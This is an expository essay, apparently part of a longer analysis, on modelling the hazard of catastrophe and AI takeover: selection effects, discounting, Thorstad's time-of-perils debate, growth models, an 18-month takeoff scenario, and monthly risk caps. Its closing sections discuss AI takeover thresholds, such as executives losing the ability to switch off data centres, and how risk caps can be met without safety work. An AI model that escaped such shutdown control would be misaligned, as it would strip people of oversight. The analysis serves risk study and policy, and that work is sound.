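A real decline in the hazard can raise the dangerous world's long-run chance of survival. In the last row, permanently halving the dangerous hazard from 10 to 5 percent a year would double that world's expected lifetime from 10 to 20 years but leave the overall long-run survival probability at 50 percent. If the hazard instead halved every ten years, the dangerous world's cumulative hazard would level off at 1.44. That world would have a 24 percent chance of lasting forever, and the overall long-run survival probability would rise to 62 percent.

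Conservation biologists have a model with the same split. According to *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025), a fluctuating animal population is certain to die out eventually if its average growth rate is zero or negative, but may persist indefinitely if the rate is positive. Suppose a population is at 100 times the extinction threshold and grows by 2 percent a year on average, with a yearly variance of 0.04. Its chance of ever dying out is 1 percent. A biologist with 30 percent credence that the growth rate is zero or negative should put the total risk at 30.7 percent. Counting the animals for another few decades could change that credence without changing the growth rate itself.

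### Counting the same decline twice

A forecast made today already includes the updates that people expect to make if they survive. The (1, 20) gamma observer's 50 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years includes the fall in the yearly estimate from 5 to 2.5 percent as safe years accumulate. If a colleague converts the 50 percent to a constant rate of 3.5 percent a year, then lowers that rate in the same proportion to account for survival, the 20-year risk comes out at 38 percent. This is 12 points too low because the colleague has counted the evidence from survival twice.

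The two-world example shows why expected learning can't lower a forecast. Credence in the dangerous world starts at 50 percent. There is a 68 percent chance that ten years pass without catastrophe, which lowers the credence to 27 percent, and a 32 percent chance of a catastrophe, which would raise it to 98 percent for any surviving observer. The probability-weighted average of the two results is the original 50 percent. People who live through safe decades see only the drop, so they can easily forget that the original forecast also included the possible rise.

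Today's estimate of total risk should fall only in response to something the forecast did not already include, such as an unexpected experimental result, a new safeguard or a better argument about how AI systems behave. Safe years lower the remaining risk, but only by the amount the forecast already implied.

### Crediting a policy with what selection did

Suppose a government in the two-world example sets up a licensing agency for AI in year 10, and the agency achieves nothing. The aggregate hazard still falls from 2.8 percent in year 10 to 1.3 percent in year 20, because catastrophes have eliminated more of the dangerous worlds. The agency's supporters could credit it with the drop. Nobody can observe the aggregate hazard directly, so they would probably cite forecasters who had lowered their yearly estimates since the agency was founded.

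An effective agency is also hard to judge this way. If it halves the hazard in both worlds from year 10, the aggregate hazard in year 20 is 0.96 percent. That is about two-thirds below the level just before the agency began, which overstates the agency's effect because most of the drop would have happened anyway. Compared with the 1.3 percent expected without an agency, the hazard is only 26 percent lower, even though the policy halved it in every world. This understates the effect because the agency, like the pause in the earlier example, let more of the dangerous worlds survive.

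Comparing policies by the probability of survival avoids both problems, because that probability is not conditional on having survived. Of the original 1,000 worlds, 604 last until year 20 with the working agency, and 558 with the useless one or none. This comparison requires an estimate of how the policy changes the hazard within each world, which cannot be inferred from a falling aggregate hazard.

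### The lowest possible discount rate

Economists use the same mathematics to value the distant future. At a constant discount rate r, a dollar in t years is worth exp(−rt) dollars today, which is the survival formula with the discount rate in place of the hazard. At 2 percent a year, a million dollars of damage in 400 years is worth $335 today, which many people consider absurdly low.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered how to discount when the future rate is unknown. He gave each scenario a probability and its own path of rates, and argued that planners should average the discount factors exp(−rt), not the rates. He proved that the rate implied by the averaged factors approaches the lowest long-run rate of any scenario. Compounding shrinks the discount factors in high-rate scenarios until they contribute almost nothing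 to the average, just as selection removes the dangerous worlds. When each scenario's rate is constant, his equation gives the implied rate's time derivative as minus the weighted variance of the rates, the same as the selection term for hazards.

Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, point out that the discount rates in different scenarios may be possible hazard rates of a survival function. They use rates of 1, 2 and 3 percent with equal probability. The implied rate starts at 2 percent, falls to 1.4 percent by year 100 and is close to 1 percent by year 400. A million dollars of damage in year 400 is therefore worth about $6,200 today, more than 18 times as much as at a flat 2 percent.

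Their own theorem covers scenarios in which each survival curve has the form 1/(1 + ht), the curve of an observer whose prior over hazards is exponential with mean h. It therefore applies to three forecasters whose priors average 1, 2 and 3 percent a year. In the long run, the pooled curve behaves like that of one forecaster with a prior average of 1.64 percent, the harmonic mean of the three. No single forecaster dominates the pooled curve, because everyone's estimated hazard tends to zero, but pooled survival still tends to zero too.

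Weitzman's result has influenced policy. Freeman, Groom and Pizer report that the UK and France have adopted schedules of declining discount rates, and consider whether the US should follow.

The economist Christian Gollier criticized this approach by pointing out that a planner who averages an investment's value at the far date, instead of its value today, ends up using the highest rate. With the three rates above and a horizon of 200 years, averaging future values implies 2.5 percent a year, while Weitzman's method implies 1.5 percent. Economists call this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, and according to Anchugina and colleagues, Gollier and Weitzman resolved it together in 2010. They concluded that the lowest rate is the right one once the calculation accounts for how much people would value extra money in each scenario. The puzzle doesn't arise for survival, because the only way to compute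 the chance of reaching a given year is to average the chances in the possible worlds.

A more serious limit is that Weitzman assumed persistent rates, which do not drift back to a common average. If low rates last a very long time but not forever, he expected his result to hold for distant centuries but fail for still more distant millennia. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) likewise derives lower far-future rates from uncertainty that is highly correlated over time, and measures the effect with two centuries of US interest rates.

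A safe world that can become dangerous again would be the AI equivalent of a drifting interest rate. Suppose the world with no hazard in the earlier table has a 0.1 percent chance each year of turning into the 10 percent world, perhaps because people dismantle a safeguard. The chance of surviving to year 1,000 then drops from 50 to 19 percent, and the chance of surviving forever drops to zero.

Weitzman later showed in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* that, under certain assumptions about climate damage, even an infinitesimal probability of a discount rate near zero makes the expected loss infinite, a result he called disturbing. Long-run conclusions about AI have the same weakness because they also depend on the credence a person gives to very low hazards.

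### Thorstad's challenge

Unlike a decline caused by selection, a decline in a single world's hazard needs a mechanism, and the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who expect such a decline have not justified it. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues against the view that reducing today's existential risk has astronomical value. He starts from Ord's model, in which every century has the same value and the same risk r of extinction. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries if r is 20 percent and 999 if r is 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whatever r is. A tenth of a high risk is a larger reduction, but the people saved face the same high risk again in the next century.

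Someone who thinks today's risk is high can escape this result by assuming a "time of perils", in which the risk is high for a few centuries and then drops to a low level for good. Thorstad calculates what a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth, in centuries, if the risk during the perils is 20 percent a century:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
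|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Only a short period of danger followed by a very low risk gives large values. Extinction is still certain in the long run (S(∞) = 0) in every cell because the later risk is constant and positive, so this dispute is only about how long the future lasts. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more varied risk paths and to reductions in risk that persist.

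Thorstad's objection is that the usual reason for thinking the risk is high, the growing power of technology, suggests that it will keep rising. He examines three reasons to expect a fall:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad finds this thin on detail. Even if all countries united, he says, their concern for extinction would grow at most twentyfold, since several already contain more than 5 percent of the world's population. He thinks the hypothesis needs a drop many times larger.
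- Richer societies may spend more on safety. Aschenbrenner developed this argument in an early model of growth and risk. Thorstad replies that the model blames consumption for the risk, whereas most of the risk that worries people comes from technology, and that it assumes societies allocate resources optimally.
- Settling other planets may protect the species. Thorstad grants that this would help against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 this century and total risk at one in six. An AI system that controlled the Earth would be unlikely to leave Mars alone.

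He sets aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI might end the danger by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage every other risk. His critics rely on this reason most. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign superintelligence with a lasting advantage over its rivals could neutralize the remaining risks, and gives a 5 or 10 percent probability to something ensuring humanity's long-term survival. In the long-run formula, S(∞) would then be at least about 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the essayist answered that it was a subjective judgement.

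In *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies to Thorstad that expected stakes can be high even if the time of perils hypothesis is unproven or probably false. If the hypothesis has a 1 percent chance of being true and the stakes would then be enormous, the expected stakes are enormous too. The safest worlds dominate long-run survival for the same reason.

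If the hazard in century N is about 1/N, which doesn't look overconfident, the chance of lasting N centuries also falls as 1/N. Catastrophe is then certain in the long run, but the expected number of centuries is infinite. A reader of that essay objected that anyone who expects a very long future must give implausibly tiny hazards for distant centuries, then withdrew the objection.

The answer to Thorstad's question, however, depends heavily on whether such a decline is real. Suppose a person gives equal credence to constant risks of 20 and 0.1 percent a century. The average of the two expected futures is about 500 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in either world. Now suppose there is a single world whose hazard really falls along the same aggregate curve. The survival probabilities are identical in every century, but the same cut is worth 5.6 centuries.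 This is because the cut in the mixture mostly saves people who will face a 20 percent risk again a century later, while the people it saves under a real decline have a safer future. A falling hazard that comes only from selection therefore does not answer Thorstad, and Chappell's 1 percent has to be credence in a world where the risk is high now and later drops.

In December 2025, Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He breaks the hypothesis into four claims: risk is 10 to 20 percent this century, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years or more. He sees no reason to assume that together they have a probability near 1 percent, or even near one in 100,000. Most strong claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, he argues,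 because so many of them exclude one another. He also warns that people who make Chappell's move repeatedly, for doubts about ethics and decision theory as well as the facts, lose orders of magnitude each time.

In the comments, Chappell said he was only explaining how expected value works and that his numbers were illustrations. He noted that Thorstad's original paper had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, which is different from showing that its probability is negligible. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was whether the credence should be below about one in 10,000.

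Thorstad's table shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on the credence given to a safer future. In the most favourable case, two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01 percent per century. Giving that future 1 percent credence adds 1.6 centuries to the value of the 10 percent cut in risk, 16 times what the constant-risk model gives. Credence of one in 10,000 adds 0.016 centuries, less than a sixth of the constant-risk value. Assuming a later risk of one in a million per century would bring the gain back to 1.6 centuries, but that is a stronger claim, and Thorstad would want still more evidence before giving it the same credence.

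The choice of hazard shape matters as much over shorter horizons. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilization collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years under several hazard structures, including a time of perils. The median estimates ranged from about 1 to 49 percent, a wider spread than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single quoted figure mostly reflects the modeller's choice of structure.

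## Published models of AI catastrophe hazard

Economists and statisticians have published formulas for the hazard of a catastrophe that would end human control or civilization. The formulas differ in what makes the hazard fall. It may fall because a richer society pays for more safety, because researchers build up knowledge that protects later systems, or because the modeller assumes that a dangerous era ends. The two economic models also leave out uncertainty about how dangerous the world is. Including it changes how much a safety measure is worth and how a regulator should interpret a monthly risk estimate.

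### Growth that pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level then adds its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there:

H(∞) = ∫ h(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

Faster progress at every technology level A shrinks each level's contribution to the cumulative hazard. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, a temporary burst of progress cannot make it finite, but a permanent acceleration sometimes can. For example, if the hazard is 1/A per year and A grows as 1 + t, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t) and catastrophe is certain in the long run. If A grows as (1 + t)² instead, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of surviving forever is 37 percent.

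The result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² falls as protective policies and tools improve on their own schedule. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the probability of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. AI would fit this case if capabilities sped up while laws and institutions kept their old pace.

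Their main model lets society respond to danger. Technology allows consumption of up to A, and a planner keeps a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process. The hazard is

h = δ A^α x^β

where δ is a constant and β is larger than both α and 1. Because α is positive, new technology raises the hazard whenever policy stays the same. Because β is larger than α, a society that held its consumption fixed while technology advanced would see its hazard fall.

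A planner would stop short of that, giving up consumption only until the last 1 percent was worth as much as the safety gained. Suppose doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. One percent of consumption is then worth an amount proportional to 1/C, where C is total consumption. Giving it up lowers the hazard h by about β percent, a gain proportional to βhV, where V is the value of society's future. The planner stops where the two are equal, so the hazard is proportional to 1/(βVC). V levels off as people grow rich, so each doubling of consumption eventually halves the hazard.

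Poor societies would keep all their consumption and let the hazard rise, while rich ones would push it down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve that shows some economic problems worsening and then improving as income rises. How fast the hazard falls depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling consumption only halves the value of an extra dollar, V keeps growing in proportion to time, the hazard falls roughly as 1/t, and catastrophe is again certain.

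The formula has no measured parameter values for AI, so any figures are illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 2, and the value of an extra dollar falling at the faster rate, consumption grows as the cube root of technology. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, the hazard halves about every 105 years. If the hazard were 0.1 percent a year at the start of the decline, the total risk would then be 14 percent. If technology improved by 4 percent a year instead, the total risk would be about 7 percent.

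A hazard that takes a century to halve falls far too slowly to protect against a danger that arrives within months or a few years. Even if AI raised technological growth to 30 percent a year, the hazard would take about eight years to halve. The wealth effect could make the distant future safer, but it offers little protection during a sudden jump in AI capability.

The model also assumes a planner who sees the danger and acts on it. Thorstad criticized the early draft for assuming optimal policy, and that criticism still applies when several companies or countries compete. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself is dangerous.

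Whether faster experimentation raises the total risk depends on how experiments interact. If each risky experiment carries the same chance of disaster whenever it happens, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog essay about the paper, quotes a result from the paper's newer version for the case where the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth raises the risk from experiments, but the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

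Suppose that existing technology carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, and that experiments add a hazard that is 1 percent a year at today's speed and grows with the square of speed. Making 50 years' worth of progress at today's speed then gives a cumulative hazard of 1. Making the same progress at half speed raises the total to 1.25, with 1 from existing technology and 0.25 from experiments. Double speed also gives 1.25, with the two contributions swapped. If existing technology were a quarter as dangerous, half speed would be the safest. Nobody has measured either hazard for AI, so the formula cannot show whether today's pace is too fast or too slow.

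### An 18-month takeoff

Gan models a much shorter period, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over that period. The hazard per month is

h = [state hazard at F + step hazard at F × speed] × e^(−K)

where K is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 to K halves both kinds of hazard at every later level of capability.

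*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals AI Futures Project published in August 2026, gives an example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in irreversible AI takeover. In the same example, the chance falls to about 40 percent if third-party assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. The forecasters say they are highly uncertain and give these numbers as an illustration.

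Gan uses the second figure, 40 percent, to estimate how well safety research works. He treats it as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power. The full-speed cumulative hazard is 1.386, and the pause itself adds 0.018. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511, so a year of research must multiply the later hazard by about 0.36, a reduction of 8.3 percent a month. This estimate is derived from a single judgment about policy, and if the figure were 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give 3.6 percent a month.

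Gan also assumes that the hazard grows steeply with capability. At full speed it rises about 250-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20 per month, even though the lab accumulates safety knowledge throughout. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. A lab that reached month 15 without a catastrophe would still have a 65 percent chance of one before the end.

Delay helps in this scenario because safety research continues while capability stands still. In one policy, the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development then takes an eighth of the lab's computers instead of half, and most of the rest can continue safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent even if that research is only 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. Customers get no service until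 month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service.

The hazard in the main model is zero after the takeoff. Gan suggests this may be because an expert-level AI still under human control could help align its successors. The assumption of zero hazard limits the total risk more than any safety research in the model does. In an appendix, he considers a state hazard that continues after the takeoff and falls only as knowledge grows, but he rescales all the hazards so that the total risk at full speed stays at 75 percent.

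Without the rescaling, the totals are very different. At full speed, the state hazard at the finish is 0.60 a month. If it then falls by 8.3 percent a month, it adds another 6.9 to the cumulative hazard, which makes catastrophe almost certain. The year of safety research followed by a repeat of the original path would carry a total risk of about 39 percent, compared with 8 percent with the rescaling, and most of that risk would come after the takeoff.

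Whether the danger ends with the takeoff also affects which policies look good. In the rescaled calculations, a ceiling on monthly hazard lowers the risk by about 10 points if the danger ends then and by 52 points if the state hazard continues. Extra knowledge acquired late in the takeoff helps much more when a long period of hazard follows.

Gan handles doubt about the productivity of safety research by asking what a regulator can guarantee in the worst case it cannot rule out, rather than averaging over the possibilities. The full-speed risk of 75 percent depends on that productivity. It rises to 94 percent if safety research is half as productive and models are equally dangerous.

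Surviving the early months would not help anyone tell those two worlds apart. Safety knowledge starts at zero in both, so their hazards are identical at first and diverge only as research accumulates. Because the hazards start out equal, survival does not initially select for the safer world. Most of the evidence about how well the research works would arrive in the last few months, along with most of the danger.

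### One set of forecasts and several hazard shapes

Sepulveda-Jimenez calls his question, the chance of collapse within 1,000 years, deliberately ill-posed. Besides the time of perils, he models the hazard in two other ways:

- In a Markov chain, civilization moves at random between stages, each with its own chance of collapse. The survival function is the probability of still being in a stage short of collapse.
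- In a causal model, the hazard at each moment depends on the paths of two unobserved quantities, the capability of technology and the quality of governance.

In a simple Markov chain model, civilization starts in a dangerous stage with a collapse rate of 10 percent a century and moves permanently to a safe stage at a rate of 20 percent a century. One third of such civilizations eventually collapse. The aggregate hazard falls over time because a growing share of the survivors have reached the safe stage. Those civilizations have become safer, so the decline is not only a selection effect.

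Sepulveda-Jimenez bases the natural extinction rate on the long survival of our species, the same evidence that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used. The other numbers come mostly from forecasts of human extinction by 2100 made by participants in a tournament on existential risk. Sepulveda-Jimenez updates a prior over the hazard rates on those forecasts, so each estimate includes uncertainty about the rates.

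A forecast of risk over one century does not determine the risk over ten, because the same forecast fits different assumptions about how the hazard changes over time. Suppose forecasters agree on a 5 percent chance of collapse over the 75 years to 2100. If the hazard stays constant, the chance within 1,000 years is 50 percent. If the danger ends in 2100, the chance stays at 5 percent. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, collapse is almost certain.

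The forecasts and the models also concern different outcomes, since the forecasters considered extinction and the models describe unrecoverable collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez includes a parameter for the relation between the two and finds that the forecasts hardly change his prior for it. A larger survey with the same question would not solve this problem.

His median estimates range from about 1 to 49 percent, but this gap may partly reflect different assumptions about AI rather than different curves fitted to the same world. The 1 percent estimate is for a case he labels "post-alignment", which presumably assumes that people have solved the problem of making AI pursue the right goals, while the 49 percent estimate comes from the causal model fitted to current conditions. The range is therefore weaker evidence about hazard shapes than it first appears. His estimates also combine every cause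 of collapse, so they do not give a hazard for AI alone.

### How uncertainty weakens a safety measure

The same proportional cut in hazard can lower the probability of catastrophe by very different amounts. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tests a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start. The policy removes nearly half of the cumulative hazard in each of two scenarios, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one and from 25 to 14 percent in the other.

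If the two scenarios are equally likely, the risk is 50 percent without the policy and 32.5 percent with it. If the 50 percent came from a single known hazard, the policy would reduce it to about 30 percent. The difference between 32.5 and 30 percent is small because the two scenarios are not far apart, and it grows as they differ more.

None of the published models applies gamma frailty to the 75 percent figure, as the following calculation does. If the hazard is known, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe implies a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and halving it raises survival from 25 to 50 percent. If 75 percent is instead an average over worlds whose frailties follow a gamma distribution with σ² = 1, survival is 1/(1 + H), where H is the average cumulative hazard. Survival of 25 percent then requires H = 3, and halving H to 1.5 raises survival to only 40 percent.

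Every row of the table starts with the same 75 percent risk:

| Variance of frailty | Average cumulative hazard | Survival after halving the hazard | Cut needed for 50% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known hazard) | 1.39 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 44% | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 3 | 40% | 3 times |
| 2 | 7.5 | 34% | 5 times |
| 4 | 64 | 30% | 17 times |

Halving the hazard adds little to the chance of survival in worlds that are already very safe or almost certainly doomed. It raises survival from 82 to 90 percent in a world with a cumulative hazard H of 0.2, from 37 to 61 percent when H is 1, and from 0.2 to 5 percent when H is 6. For small proportional cuts, the gain in survival is proportional to H × e^(−H), which is largest when H is 1.

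With σ² = 1, halving the hazard raises survival by 15 percentage points. About 10 of those points come from worlds with a cumulative hazard between 1 and 5, which have 53 percent of the credence. Worlds with a cumulative hazard above 5 have 19 percent of the credence and account for a quarter of the total risk, but they contribute less than one point.

Two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent can reasonably disagree about whether a measure is worth taking, even if they agree that it would halve the hazard. The one who is more certain of the hazard's size should expect the measure to lower that probability more. A forecaster who reports only a single probability leaves out how certain they are about the hazard, which readers need to know to estimate the measure's benefit.

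Frailty also lowers the estimated remaining risk after survival to month 15 of the 18-month scenario. That risk is 65 percent if the hazard is known, and 56 percent if the hazard in every month is multiplied by a frailty with σ² = 1. Survival to month 15 makes a low frailty more likely, which reduces the estimate, but most of the exposure comes after that month.

### A cap on monthly risk

If three companies each operated at the AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1 percent risk a month, the total risk would reach 40 percent, or a cumulative hazard of 0.51, in 17 months. The project's forecasters call this cap enormously high. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is nearly 14,000 times that rate.

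A monthly cap limits total risk only if something also limits the number of months. Three companies that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would together have a 59 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan makes the same point about the ceiling in his scenario, which works out to 1.6 percent a month per company and guarantees only that the risk over 30 months stays below 77 percent. He notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly.

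The cap can raise total risk if safety research is weak. In Gan's scenario where that research is a quarter as productive as he otherwise assumes, and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, a lab needs 52 extra months to stay under the cap. Its chance of catastrophe rises to 95 percent because it faces a lower hazard for so much longer. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a cap in the leading country also raises the world's risk, though it lowers that country's own. The cap slows the leader late in the takeoff, which gives a racing rival time to catch up when capability is high and development most dangerous.

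When the hazard is uncertain, a company can also meet a cap by waiting. Suppose an assessor has a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 50 months, so the first estimate is 2 percent a month. After 50 months without a catastrophe, the estimate falls to 1/(50 + 50), or 1 percent, and the company meets the cap without any safety work. Under the assessor's prior, the chance of a catastrophe during those 50 months was 50 percent.

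A less certain assessor would approve the same company sooner:

| Safe months | a = 1, b = 50 | a = 0.25, b = 12.5 | Certain of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

A company that could choose its assessor would benefit from picking the most uncertain one. The estimates in the second column are valid updates, and a regulator who ignored them would lose information about the danger. But they measure what the assessor has learned, not the company's actions, which the cap is supposed to reward.

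Averaging several assessors' estimates, as the AI Futures Project proposes, can have the same effect if the regulator changes the assessors' weights over time. Suppose one assessor is sure the hazard is 3.9 percent a month and another is sure it is 0.1 percent, for an average of 2 percent. If the regulator shifts weight towards whichever assessor better predicted the safe record, the average drops below 1 percent after 31 months, though neither assessor has changed their estimate.

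To avoid giving credit for survival alone, an assessor would have to report both the current estimate and the one they predicted at the start for this date, assuming the company did nothing. In the first example, that benchmark is 1 percent at month 50, so an estimate of 1 percent then shows no progress.

Comparing a company's estimated hazard with the benchmark does not fully measure the effect of its safety work. Suppose the company halves the hazard from the first month in every world the assessor considers possible. Its 50 months then count as only 25 months of exposure to the original hazard, so the assessor estimates the original hazard at 1/75, or 1.33 percent, and the reduced hazard at 0.67 percent. That is only a third below the benchmark, although the company halved the hazard. The assessor should therefore also report the factor by which the safety measures change the hazard within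 each world. A regulator who wanted the cap to respond only to safety work could multiply the starting estimate of 2 percent by that factor, which gives 1 percent here and leaves an idle company at 2 percent.

The assessor would also need to say which systems the safe months covered. When a company releases a much stronger model, safe months with the old one may be weak evidence about the new one, and the estimate should move back towards its starting value. A running total of the hazard across all models would show how much of any overall risk budget the company had used.

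Finally, assessors have to agree on which event to assess. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI takeover is likely to happen in steps. An early threshold would be the point at which a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, and a late one would be more than a billion deaths. If an assessor moved from the early threshold to the late one, the company's assessed risk could fall sharply even though its systems had not changed. The project's forecasters prefer early thresholds because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time a late one is crossed.
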